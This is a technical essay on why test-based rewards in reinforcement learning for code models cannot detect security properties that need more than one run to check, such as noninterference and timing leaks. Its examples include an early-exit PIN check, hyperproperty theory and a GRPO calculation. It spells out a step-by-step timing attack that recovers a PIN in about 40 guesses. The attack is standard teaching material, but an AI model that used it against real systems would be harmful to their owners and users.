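# Why test-based rewards cannot capture security properties of generated code

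## How code models are rewarded for passing tests, and what security asks of a program

Large language models learn to write software mostly by imitating existing code. Many are then trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the score usually comes from running the program on prepared inputs and rewarding outputs that match the correct answers, which someone has written down in advance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call this a standard recipe for improving models after their initial training.

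Tests of this kind check that a program does what it should. Security also depends on what a program must not do, and tests can catch some of these violations. For example, a program that writes past the end of a memory buffer does so in a particular run, so a test that triggers that run can catch it. But whether an outsider can learn a secret by watching a program depends on what the program would have shown if the secret had been different, so checking for a leak means comparing several runs. Theorists call requirements on a program's whole set of runs hyperproperties. A reward computed from one run at a time, using only the run's answer, can miss the differences between runs completely.

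### From test results to a reward

A run is one execution of a program on one input, including everything an observer could record, such as the answer, any messages and the time it took. Papers also call this a "trace" or an "execution". A unit test makes one run on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test of a sorting function might use the list 3, 1, 2 as input and expect 1, 2, 3. The test either passes or fails, and the reward usually depends on nothing else from the run.

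Li and colleagues use a simple form of the training loop in their experiments. In each round, the model receives 64 programming problems and writes 16 programs for each. A harness, which is software that executes the programs and collects the outcomes, runs every program on the tests for its problem. If a program passes m of K tests, its pass rate is m/K. The reward can be the pass rate itself, or it can be binary, 1 when m = K and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine of ten tests gets 0.9 under the first rule and 0 under the second. The training procedure then compares each program's reward with those of the other programs for the same problem, and changes the model's weights to make programs with higher rewards more probable. The updated model writes the programs for the next round, and there are 768 updates in all.

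People who train these models still disagree about whether to use the binary reward or the pass rate. The binary reward gives no guidance on hard problems where every attempt fails, which is why people try the pass rate. But Li and colleagues found that the pass rate did not reliably produce a better model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, saw training on the raw pass rate collapse for agents that edit whole software projects. They partly blame the mix of tests, most of which only check that old features still work, so a model can lose more reward by changing something than it can gain. The choice of rule hardly matters for secrets, because both rules turn a list of passes and fails into a number, and two programs with the same list get the same number.

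DeepSWE shows how much a model can improve with the binary rule as its only reward. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes its training. The developers started with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and skipped the usual preliminary step of having it imitate a stronger model's solutions. They gave it 4,500 tasks from real software projects, with eight attempts at a task each time it came up. An attempt earned 1 if the edited project passed every selected test within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. After 200 rounds, the model solved 42.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, up from about 23% before training.

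Newer and much larger models are trained in a similar way. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks by reinforcement learning alone. In 1,000 of these tasks, the model must change a code repository. The reward is the share of hidden tests of the new behaviour that pass, but it drops to zero if any test of existing behaviour fails. For example, a change that passes 3 of 12 hidden tests earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an old feature earns nothing. The other 700 tasks use checking programs that experts wrote to inspect the final state of a computer environment. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to the one above, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

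A test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, and a model can pass it while being wrong on the rest, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 17,861 training tasks whose tests correctly distinguished the broken project from the repaired one. On 5,351 of them, about 30%, a plausible but wrong patch still earned full reward. They wrote stronger tests for some of these tasks, and models trained on the result did better. Stronger tests help because a wrong patch gives a wrong result on some input, which a test could check. But a program can leak a secret while giving the right answer on every input, and tests that check only its answers cannot detect the leak.

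### Secret data, public data and the observer

An analysis of leaks first divides a program's data into secret data, which an outsider must not learn, and public data, which an outsider may supply or see. These are often called "high" and "low" in the literature. The basic requirement is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. A program satisfies it if changing only the secret inputs never changes what an outsider can observe.

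*NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) gives about the smallest program that fails it. The program adds a public number to a secret one and returns the sum to the outsider. With public input 0, it returns 0 when the secret is 0 and 1 when the secret is 1. The program involves no chance and the public input was the same in both runs, so only the secret can account for the difference. Both runs are needed to prove the leak, because a program that always adds 1 to the public input would also return 1 without revealing any secret.

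Whether a program leaks secrets depends on what an attacker is assumed to observe. An attacker who can time the program learns more than one who sees only the returned value. *DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) traces timing attacks back to Paul Kocher, who showed in 1996 that careful timing could recover the secret keys of RSA and other cryptographic systems. Other researchers later did this remotely against OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The standard defence is constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on secrets. Despite the name, such code may still take longer on a longer public input.

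### A PIN check in two versions

Take a function that compares a four-digit PIN with a guess. The PIN is secret and the guess is public. Here are two ways to write it in Python, with both values as strings of four digits:

```python
def check_early_exit(pin, guess):
    for i in range(4):
        if pin[i] != guess[i]:
            return False
    return True

def check_all_digits(pin, guess):
    difference = 0
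    for i in range(4):
        difference |= int(pin[i]) ^ int(guess[i])
    return difference == 0
```

The first version stops at the first wrong digit. The second always compares all four digits before deciding. It uses `^`, which gives zero only when two digits are equal, and `|=`, which keeps the result nonzero after any mismatch. Each pair of digits compared counts as one step.

Both versions return True for the right PIN and False for a wrong one. A tester could run all 100 million combinations of 10,000 possible PINs and 10,000 possible guesses, and the two functions would agree on every one. Each has a pass rate of 1. Njungle and colleagues rightly describe the early-exit form of a password check as "simple and functionally correct".

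Now suppose the attacker can count steps.

| PIN (secret) | Guess (public) | Answer | Steps, early exit | Steps, all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 0000 | wrong | 1 | 4 |
| 0234 | 0000 | wrong | 2 | 4 |

If the secret is 1234, the guess 0000 fails on the first digit, and the early-exit version stops after one step. If the secret is 0234, the first digit matches but the second does not, so it stops after two. Both runs reject the same guess, but the number of steps depends on the secret.

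An attack follows directly. The attacker tries 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on until a guess takes more than one step, which gives away the first digit after ten guesses at most. Then the attacker keeps that digit and varies the second until the count goes past two, and does the same for the third. The last digit is slightly different, because every guess with three right digits takes four steps, and there the attacker has to rely on the answer itself. That makes at most 4 × 10 = 40 guesses, where someone without the step count may need all 10,000. (Forty is generous. If nine guesses have failed to turn up a digit, it must be the tenth.)

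With the early exit, an attacker needs fewer guesses because each one reveals more about the PIN. If the program always checks all the digits, rejecting 0000 rules out only one PIN. If it stops at the first wrong digit, the step count also narrows the possibilities: 9,000 of the 10,000 PINs give one step, 900 give two, 90 give three, and 10 give four. An attacker who sees two steps has only 900 possible PINs left.

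The gap grows quickly with password length. For a nine-letter password, Blackwell and colleagues count 9 × 26 = 234 guesses instead of 26 to the ninth power, which is more than five trillion. The password is little safer if the attacker doesn't know its length. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) describes an attacker who first times guesses of different lengths to find the correct length, then works through the characters as above.

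Measurements confirm this. Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Hardware Security Education to All*, teach the attack to undergraduates with an early-exit password check for the Intel 8051, a simple microcontroller. Eight guesses took between 122 and 291 machine cycles. The students then rewrite the comparison to process every character and time it again. Njungle and colleagues counted instructions for C versions of both checks, with the password "secret" and the guesses "secret" and "secure". When the GCC compiler translated the code without optimization, the early-exit version executed 242 load instructions for "secret" and 153 for "secure", while the full comparison executed 259 for each. The counts varied with the compiler and its settings, but in all six combinations they tried, the two guesses had different load counts with the early exit and equal counts with the full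 comparison.

Both demonstrations keep the password fixed and vary the guess. This matches the attacker's view and is convenient in a laboratory. Noninterference, however, calls for keeping the guess fixed and changing the secret, as in the table, because a program may treat two public inputs differently without leaking anything.

### Releasing the answer and nothing more

Strict noninterference rules out the good version too. The program answers yes to the guess 1234 if the PIN is 1234 and no if it is 0234, so changing the secret changes what the outsider sees. No useful PIN check can avoid this. As Sabelfeld and Sands note in *Declassification*, the attacker learns even from a refusal that the PIN is not the one just tried.

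So the policy needs an exception that permits some information to be released, which the literature calls "declassification". Sabelfeld and Myers define such an exception precisely in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. The programmer states which facts about the secrets may be released, which they call escape hatches. If two runs have the same public inputs and agree on those facts, an outsider must see no difference between them.

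For the PIN check, the only stated fact is whether the guess equals the PIN. The guess 1234 against the PINs 1234 and 0234 is excluded because the fact is true in one run and false in the other. The guess 0000 against the same two PINs is included because it is wrong both times. For that guess, the all-digits version gives "wrong" after four steps in both runs, which is fine. The early-exit version takes one step in the first run and two in the second, which is a violation. This result depends on counting steps as observable. The formal definition in Sabelfeld and Myers compares only the final values of a program's variables, so under it the two versions are equally good.

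Naming an exception does not guarantee that a program stays within it. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a payroll program that may publish the average salary. A rogue version first overwrites every salary with one employee's, then publishes the "average". Suppose the first employee earns 2 and the second earns 3 in one run, and their salaries are swapped in another. The true average is 2.5 in both runs, so the output should be the same, but the rogue program prints 2 in one and 3 in the other.

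Permitted releases of information can also add up. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop log up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase but doesn't specify who picks them, so an attacker who asks for different digits each time eventually learns the whole number. Yes-or-no answers about a PIN accumulate in the same way, which is why cash machines limit the number of tries. The system around the check enforces that limit, and how much it helps depends on which version of the check the system uses. With 40 tries at a randomly chosen PIN, an attacker would succeed 0.4% of the time against the all-digits version and every time against the early-exit version.

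## What theory says a finite number of runs can show

Proving that the early-exit PIN check leaks took two runs. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) worked out which requirements can be shown to fail in this way. They describe a program as the set of all the runs it can produce and sort requirements by the kind of condition each places on that set.

### Conditions on a run and conditions on a program

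Let T be the set of every run a program can produce, across all inputs and all random choices. A trace property P is a set of acceptable runs, and the program meets it when

T ⊆ P

that is, when each of its runs is acceptable. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the rule that a program must not write to the network after reading a file. Anyone with a record of one run can check that run against the rule without knowing anything about the others.

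A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs. Each member of H is the complete behaviour of some acceptable program, and a program meets the requirement when

T ∈ H

A checker can test T ⊆ P one run at a time, whereas T ∈ H is a condition on T as a whole. Trace properties are a special case of hyperproperties, since "every run is in P" is itself a condition on T. In that case, H is the set of all subsets of P. In practice, people mostly use "hyperproperty" for requirements that no trace property can express.

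Noninterference is older than this vocabulary. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered several users who give commands to one machine. A group of users does not interfere with another user u if, for every sequence of commands w,

view(w, u) = view(purge(w), u)

Here view(w, u) is what u sees after the machine has carried out w, and purge(w) is the same sequence without the group's commands. The word "purge" comes from a later restatement, Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992). Suppose Alice saves a file and Bob then lists the directory. Purging Alice's command leaves only Bob's. If Alice must not interfere with Bob, he has to see the same listing in both cases, so the original definition already compares two runs.

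For programs that take all their inputs at the start, Clarkson and Schneider use a version called observational determinism. It requires that any two runs t and t′ in T with the same public inputs look the same to the outsider throughout, even if their secrets differ. This is the noninterference of the PIN example, before any permitted release. For programs that exchange messages with the outsider as they run, an earlier version of the paper, *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008), compares runs event by event. If two runs agree on their first j − 1 public events and the next one is an output, it must be the same output in both.

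Observational determinism rejects programs whose public output is random, even if the randomness is unrelated to any secret. A program that shows the outsider a coin flip fails because, of two runs with the same public input, one can show heads and the other tails. Generalized noninterference allows the coin flip. For any two runs t₁ and t₂ in T, it requires a third run t₃ in T with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. Whatever the outsider sees is therefore consistent with every possible secret.

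A program that holds a one-bit secret and displays a random bit has four possible runs, one for each combination of secret and displayed bit. Together, these runs satisfy generalized noninterference. But this requirement is weak, because a program that displays the true secret 99% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise has the same four runs and so also satisfies it. Clarkson and Schneider also formalize a probabilistic version, which requires each public outcome to have the same probability whatever the secret is.

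### Confirming a requirement and refuting it

Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who watches a program from outside and can reset it at any moment to start a new run. After any finite time, the observer has a finite number of runs, some of them cut short. It may be impossible to confirm from these runs that the program meets a requirement, or to show that it fails the requirement when it does. People who say that testing can't establish security may mean either problem, but the two have different causes.

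When the possible inputs are unlimited, a finite number of runs cannot on their own confirm that a program satisfies a trace property or a hyperproperty. A function that has sorted a million lists correctly may still scramble the first list with 1,001 items. A password check that has handled a million guesses safely may still print the password when the guess is one particular string of 30 characters. More tests make such failures less likely but can't rule them out without knowledge from outside the runs. For example, if a tester already knows that a function is a polynomial of degree at most three, its correct values at four different inputs determine the function.

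The simplest knowledge that helps a tester is that the inputs are few. The PIN check has only 100 million possible runs, provided that it involves no chance and keeps nothing from one run to the next. A tester who makes all of them has the whole of T and can confirm any requirement on it, including noninterference with the permitted release. For each guess, the tester can pick one PIN that doesn't match it as a reference and check that the other 9,998 give the same number of steps. This takes just under 100 million comparisons, while comparing every pair of runs with the same guess and two different wrong PINs would take about 500 billion.

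Running every possible input quickly becomes infeasible as inputs grow. Replacing the PIN and the guess with two 64-bit numbers requires 2¹²⁸ runs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would take about 10²² years at a billion runs a second. The method also requires observations to be repeatable. Step counts are repeatable, but running time on a real processor varies with whatever else the machine is doing, so one run per input no longer covers every observation the program could produce.

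The two kinds of requirement differ in what a tester needs to show that a program violates them. If a program violates a trace property, at least one of its runs lies outside P, and that run alone is enough to show the violation. A program can violate a hyperproperty even if each of its runs is harmless on its own.

In *Lecture Notes on Information Flow*, Fredrikson shows this with a guessing game. Three programs each use two one-bit variables, x and y, and y always starts at 0. If x is secret and y is public, only the first program leaks.

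| Program | Final y when x starts at 0 | Final y when x starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set y to the opposite of x | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Set x to 0 and y to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Set x to 1 and y to 0 | 0 | 0 |

One player chooses a starting value for x. The other secretly picks program 1 or program 2, runs it, and shows the first player every intermediate state. If the first player chose 0, both programs would produce the same states, so the player can only guess which one ran. If the player can see a run for each starting value, the game is easy, because y ends at 1 in one run and 0 in the other only if the program is program 1.

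No single run can prove that a program violates observational determinism. For any run t, a program whose only possible run is t satisfies the property, because it has no second run that could differ from the first. It follows that no trace property is equivalent to observational determinism, since such a property would have to accept every individual run and would therefore accept every program, including leaky ones. *Hyperfuzzing* (2023) makes a similar point about testing: demonstrating a failure of noninterference takes a pair of tests, called a hypertest. A monitor attached to a live system may never observe the second run it needs, and *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) deals with monitors that construct some runs themselves.

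### How many runs a refutation takes

A run may also go on forever, and a tester sees only the beginning of it. A trace property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that already settles the matter:

t ∉ P ⇒ there is a finite beginning m of t such that every run starting with m is outside P

A finite run can show that a program violates a safety property, such as never writing outside an array, because nothing the program does later can undo the write. A liveness property is one that every finite run can still go on to satisfy. The standard example is "every request eventually gets an answer". A tester who has waited an hour for an answer can't rule out that it will come in the next minute. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) credits these definitions to Alpern and Schneider, who made precise Leslie Lamport's informal distinction between bad things that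 must not happen and good things that must. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes a finer classification by Peled and Havelund, which separates requirements by whether a finite run can always, sometimes or never refute them, and likewise by whether it can satisfy them. The rule about answering requests is in both "never" classes, because an unanswered request may still get its answer and a system that has answered every request so far may ignore the next one.

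Clarkson and Schneider carry safety over to hyperproperties by replacing the bad beginning with a finite set M of partial runs. The set M is part of a program's behaviour if each run in M is the beginning of some run in T. A hyperproperty H is k-safety if

T ∉ H ⇒ there is a set M of at most k partial runs of T such that every program that can produce M is outside H

When k = 1, k-safety is ordinary safety. Observational determinism is a 2-safety property, and its bad set is a pair of runs that look the same to an outsider at first but later look different.

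Larger values of k are rarer in practice, but secret sharing provides an example. Suppose a system splits a key into five shares, any four of which are useless, and each run hands out at most one share. The requirement that the system never hand out all five shares across all its runs is 5-safety. A requirement that covers splits into any number of shares is not k-safety for any fixed k, because the number of runs needed to show a violation grows with the number of shares, though it is always finite.

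For the remaining requirements, a finite number of runs can't even show a violation. A hyperproperty is hyperliveness if any finite set of partial runs could belong to a program that meets it. Generalized noninterference is in this class. If a tester has seen t₁ and t₂ but not the required t₃, the program may still produce t₃ in a later run. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also in this class, because a program that has been slow so far may have any number of fast runs that the tester hasn't seen.

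Suppose a program halts if a secret bit is 0 and loops forever if it is 1. Clarkson and Schneider show that a requirement forbidding such leaks is neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness if it counts halting as visible. Two complete runs refute the requirement, but one of them never ends, and a tester watching it can't tell at any point whether it is looping forever or just slow. Testers get around this by setting a time limit. If the requirement says that an outsider must not see one run finish within five minutes and the other fail to, two finite runs can refute it.

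The table collects these cases for a program with unlimited inputs, seen only from outside.

| Requirement | One finite run | Two finite runs | Any finite number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write outside an array | can refute | can refute | can refute |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | neither | neither | neither |
| Observational determinism | neither | can refute | can refute |
| Never hand out all five shares, at most one per run | neither | neither | can refute, with five |
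| Generalized noninterference | neither | neither | neither |
| Mean response time of at most one second | neither | neither | neither |
| The program violates observational determinism | neither | can confirm | can confirm |

A finite number of runs can confirm that generated code has a security fault, but not that it has none.

### A pair of runs as one run of a doubled program

Whether a tester is looking at one run or two depends partly on what counts as the program. Suppose `check` is either version of the PIN check, changed so that it returns the number of steps along with the answer:

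```python
def check_pair(pin_a, pin_b, guess):
    answer_a, steps_a = check(pin_a, guess)
    answer_b, steps_b = check(pin_b, guess)
    return answer_a != answer_b or steps_a == steps_b
```

The last line applies the permitted release by requiring equal step counts only when the two answers are the same. With the early exit, the guess 0000 takes 1 step against the PIN 1234 and 2 steps against 0234, so `check_pair` returns False. It should return True on every input, so this is an ordinary test failure on one run of a slightly larger program.

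Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same move works for every k-safety hyperproperty. Let Sᵏ be the program made of k copies of S, so that one run of Sᵏ is k runs of S side by side. For every k-safety hyperproperty K there is an ordinary safety property K′ such that

S meets K exactly when Sᵏ meets K′

The proof builds K′ from bad sets, which are sets of at most k partial runs such that any program able to produce them all violates K. K′ forbids every run of Sᵏ that begins with the members of a bad set laid side by side. If S violates K, it can produce a bad set, so some run of Sᵏ begins with that set and violates K′. Conversely, a run of Sᵏ that violates K′ consists of runs of S that begin with the members of a bad set, so S violates K.

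Earlier researchers had done this to prove, rather than test, particular forms of noninterference, and joining copies (self-composition) is still a standard way to set up such proofs. Clarkson and Schneider's theorem covers those results and extends them to any k. It does not apply to generalized noninterference, since no finite set of runs can show a violation, or to the secret-sharing rule that has no fixed k.

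The theorem means that a single test of the doubled program can catch a leak. The tester must be able to set the secret, which is possible when testing one's own code but not when probing someone else's server. Confirming that there is no leak becomes no easier, because the doubled program has more inputs than the original. `check_pair` takes two PINs and a guess, so it has 10¹² input combinations, compared with 10⁸ for `check`.

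### Rules for single runs that are strict enough

A tester can also avoid the second run by demanding more than noninterference. This works because, by another of Clarkson and Schneider's theorems, every safety hyperproperty is subset closed. If a program satisfies such a property, so does any program whose runs are a subset of the first program's.

If the smaller program violated the requirement, it could produce some finite set M of runs such that any program able to produce M violates the requirement. The larger program can produce all the same runs, including M, so it would also be in violation. In the case of observational determinism, a violation is a pair of runs that conflict, and removing runs can't create such a pair.

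Generalized noninterference is not subset closed, because it requires certain runs to exist. For example, if we start with the program that displays a random bit and remove the two runs in which that bit differs from the secret, the remaining program displays the secret. This has long caused practical problems, since programmers often develop software from a loose description by narrowing down the choices. Clarkson and Schneider point out that such narrowing never breaks a trace property or a safety hyperproperty, but it can break other hyperproperties.

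Suppose a trace property P, viewed as a set of runs, meets observational determinism. Observational determinism is closed under subsets, so any program with T ⊆ P meets it too. Requiring each run separately to be in P therefore guarantees a condition on every pair of runs.

Rules like this are easy to write down. It is enough to fix everything the outsider sees as a function of the public input:

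observation = f(public input)

Two runs that satisfy this rule and have the same public input must look the same to the outsider. If the program is permitted to release a fact, f may also use that fact. For the PIN check, the rule could be that the answer is right and the program takes exactly four steps. One run of the early-exit version, with the PIN 1234 and the guess 0000, breaks the rule because it takes only one step.

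That run proves only that the program broke the rule. A PIN check that always compared all four digits in one step would break it too, but leak nothing. Judging programs by single runs therefore means failing some safe ones. This is a small problem when the observation is a returned value, because whoever writes the tests has to know the correct value anyway. It is a much bigger problem for timing, because instruction counts depend on the compiler and its settings, and a rule that fixed the exact count would have to change with them.

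A finite number of runs cannot confirm any subset-closed requirement that rules out at least one program, unless the tester knows something more about the program. If some finite set of runs M could confirm such a requirement, every program able to produce M would meet it. Any other program could be enlarged by adding the runs needed to produce M, and the enlarged program would meet the requirement. The original program is a subset of the enlarged one, so it would meet the requirement too. The requirement would then rule out no programs, which contradicts the assumption that it rules out at least one.

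Taint tracking is a widely used substitute for noninterference that applies to single runs, and Fredrikson discusses its difficulties in some detail. A tool marks the secret variables as tainted, marks any variable that stores a value computed from a tainted one, and raises an alarm if the taint reaches a variable the outsider can see. This catches a secret copied through several variables. But program 1 of the guessing game uses x to choose between "set y to 0" and "set y to 1". Neither assignment copies anything from x, so no taint reaches y and the tool misses the leak.

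The obvious fix is to taint every variable that the program assigns after a branch on a secret. This catches program 1, but it also taints variables that get the same value whichever way the branch goes. Suppose one side of the branch sets y to 0 and the other sets it to the result of a complicated function that always returns 0. Nothing leaks, but the tool can't establish that from one run, because it depends on what the other side would have done. Fredrikson notes that even deciding when a branch has stopped affecting the program can require predicting, for example, the next message from the network.

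Rushby gives a way to get a guarantee for whole runs from conditions on single steps. The starting point is a decision, for each user, about which states of the machine look the same to that user. The machine then has to meet these conditions:

- States that look the same to a user give that user the same outputs.
- An action applied to two such states leads to two states that again look the same.
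- An action by someone who must not interfere with the user leaves the state looking the same as before.

If every possible step meets these conditions, the machine satisfies noninterference for command sequences of any length. This result, proved by induction on the length of the sequence, is a version of what Goguen and Meseguer called the unwinding theorem. The second condition still compares pairs of states, but only one step at a time. Rushby uses the theorem to show that a simple access-control mechanism, which only decides who may read and change what, can enforce noninterference under certain assumptions about the mechanism.

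### Which weaknesses need more than one run

Some security requirements can be checked one run at a time, without comparing runs. Clarkson and Schneider give access control as an example of a trace property, and specifically a safety property. It requires that the requesting user have the right to perform each operation at the moment it occurs, so a single forbidden operation violates it. They also found that none of the information-flow requirements they examined could be expressed as trace properties. Calling security a hyperproperty is true but doesn't distinguish these two kinds of requirement, because every trace property is also a hyperproperty.

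The usual division of security into confidentiality, integrity and availability doesn't determine how many runs it takes to show a violation either. Clarkson and Schneider classify some integrity requirements as safety properties, others as safety hyperproperties and others as hyperliveness. For availability, a maximum response time is a safety property and a mean response time is hyperliveness. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) instead uses trace properties for the security of programs and hyperproperties for the security of protocols, in which several parties exchange messages over a network. This division leaves out programs like the early-exit PIN check, which leak information without any protocol.

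Attacks divide in a similar way. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* defines an exploit as attacker code that makes a compiled program do something its source code doesn't allow. The paper proves that some exploits produce a single run that the source code rules out, while others produce only runs that the source code allows individually but not together.

The weaknesses that programmers actually introduce give a rough idea of how common each kind is. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the security community's catalogue of weakness types. *SEEK* (2026) distinguishes it from the CVE list, which records actual vulnerabilities in particular products. *Streamlining Security Vulnerability Triage with Large Language Models* (2025) gives cross-site scripting (CWE-79), SQL injection (CWE-89) and buffer overflows (CWE-120) as examples of well-documented entries. These three and eight other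 familiar weaknesses fall under the definitions above as follows.

| Weakness | Runs needed | What shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | A write lands outside the buffer |
| Reading past the end of a buffer | 1 | A read goes outside the buffer |
| SQL injection | 1 | Part of a user's input runs as a database command |
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | Part of a user's input runs as a script in someone's browser |
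| Path traversal | 1 | The program opens a file outside the permitted folder |
| Missing authorization | 1 | A user without the right to do something does it |
| Slow responses | 1 for a maximum, no finite number for a mean | A response exceeds the maximum |
| Password in a log file | 1 in practice, 2 in strict theory | A password made up for the test turns up in the log |
| Timing leak | 2 | The time changes when only the secret changes |
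| Response that reveals whether an account exists | 2 | The reply to a failed login changes when only the existence of the account changes |
| Predictable session tokens | 2 or more, without certainty | Tokens repeat or follow a pattern |

So most of these kinds of weakness show in one run, but this count doesn't measure how often each kind occurs or how much damage it does.

Some entries depend on how much the tester can see. Showing SQL injection takes one run if the tester can read the commands that reach the database. A tester who sees only the resulting web pages may have to compare the pages returned by two requests, one with an added condition that is always true and one with an added condition that is always false. Strictly, showing that a password has leaked into a log takes two runs, since the program might have printed the same characters by coincidence. Fredrikson raises this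 possibility for a variable that ends up equal to a secret. But if the tester plants a random 128-bit password, a program that ignores it has a negligible chance of printing it, so one run is practically proof. This works only for secrets that the program prints in full. The early-exit PIN check never prints the PIN, so the tester can't find a leak by searching the record of one run.

A breach of secrecy can also have a cause that shows in one run. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain private keys. The program read past the end of a buffer, and a tool that checks memory accesses can flag that in one run without knowing which data is secret. *Hyperfuzzing* mentions that the faulty version of OpenSSL has become a benchmark for ordinary fuzzers, which try huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for known patterns of error. The paper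 contrasts this approach with testing pairs of runs, which can find a leak whatever its cause.

Revealing whether an account exists is closer to the PIN check. Suppose a website answers a failed login with "wrong password" if the address belongs to a customer and "no such account" if it doesn't. Both messages are true and neither lets anyone in, but the difference between them lets a stranger check whether an address belongs to a customer. The secret is whether the account exists, and the public input is the address and a wrong password. A strict test submits the same address and password to two copies of the site, one with the account and one without. Testers often take a shortcut and try a registered address and an unregistered one on the same site, which changes the public input along with the secret.

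Goguen and Meseguer describe a similar case. Suppose some users may create, change and delete a file but must not interfere with user u. If the file did not exist at the start, u must always be told that it doesn't exist, whatever the others have done. Access control alone doesn't ensure this. If a system answers "permission denied" for files that exist and "not found" for those that don't, it refuses every forbidden request and each run complies with the access rules, but u still learns which files exist. Jia (2025), in *Information Flow Type Systems*, accordingly calls information-flow security a global property and stronger than access control.

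## What follows for a reward computed from test runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a basic test harness, about twenty lines of Python, as a teaching example. The harness writes the model's program and the tests to a temporary folder and runs them with pytest, a standard testing tool. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass within three seconds and 0 otherwise. The harness also captures everything the program prints, but the reward doesn't depend on it.

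Both versions of the PIN check get a reward of 1 from this harness because both always give the right answer. Adding more tests of the same kind would not change either reward, and the same limitation applies to far more than PIN checks.

### Same records, same reward

Suppose a harness runs a program p on the inputs x₁ to xₙ, and let rec(p, x) be whatever it records from the run on x. The reward is some function g of the records:

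R(p) = g(rec(p, x₁), …, rec(p, xₙ))

If another program q has the same records on all n inputs, then R(p) = R(q), since g receives the same values both times. This holds for any g, whether it is the binary rule, the pass rate or a complicated formula that compares runs with one another. It also holds however much p and q differ in ways the records don't show, so p may leak every secret it handles while q leaks none, and both still get the same reward.

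Test records can miss a leak because the harness doesn't record the channel through which the secret escapes, such as running time, or because it never runs the inputs that trigger the leak. The early-exit PIN check leaks through an unrecorded channel, so checking more answers won't reveal it. If the harness also records step counts, two well-chosen runs are enough to expose the leak, because noninterference is a 2-safety property. But g must then compare those two runs with each other, and a unit-test reward only compares each result with its expected value.

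Now suppose the harness draws its inputs at random. Let δ be the chance that a single test gives p and q different records, and assume that neither program involves chance itself. Run both programs on the same n random inputs. The chance that at least one input separates them is at most nδ, because the chance that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If no input separates the programs, their rewards are equal. If one does, the rewards differ by at most 1, provided that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. On average, then,

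|E[R(p)] − E[R(q)]| ≤ nδ

The binary reward can come close to this limit. Suppose p passes every test and q fails one in a thousand. With 100 independent tests, q's expected reward is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, which is 0.095 below p's, and the limit is 0.1. Under the pass rate, the difference is only 0.001 however many tests there are, because q's expected pass rate equals its chance of passing one test. The binary reward therefore gives a stronger signal for rare faults that show in the records.

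### One update on eight PIN checks

A common way to compare the rewards of programs for the same problem is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each program in the group an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a program more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that with pass/fail rewards and a chance p of passing, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1−p)) for a fail. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same formula for a finite group, with p as the share of programs that passed.

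Suppose the model writes eight PIN checks. Three exit early, three compare all the digits, and two give wrong answers. Six of the eight pass, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Every passing program gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = 0.577, whether or not it leaks. The right-hand columns of the table show the effect of adding a bonus of 0.1 for programs that exit early when they can.

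| Version | Number | Reward | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early exit | 3 | 1 | 0.577 | 1.1 | 0.684 |
| All digits | 3 | 1 | 0.577 | 1 | 0.465 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 0 | −1.732 | 0 | −1.724 |

Without the bonus, the update favours working programs over broken ones and is neutral between the leaky and the safe version. Mroueh's first theorem describes where repeated updates of this kind lead. It assumes that each round finds the best possible model, with a penalty for moving away from the original one. After round n, the probability of writing program o is

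πₙ(o) = π_ref(o) · exp(w(r)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(o) is the original model's probability of writing o, and w(r) is a weight that depends on the program only through its reward r. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two programs have the same reward, the other terms cancel, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the original model. So if the original model wrote the early exit three times as often as the safe version, and both earn the same reward, the trained model will also write it three times as often.

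Training can still make leaky code more common. If a model starts out writing the early exit 60% of the time, the full comparison 20% and a broken check 20%, the first two approach 75% and 25% as training drives the broken checks towards zero. Leaky code increases because the model writes more working code, and three quarters of its working code leaks, as it did before training.

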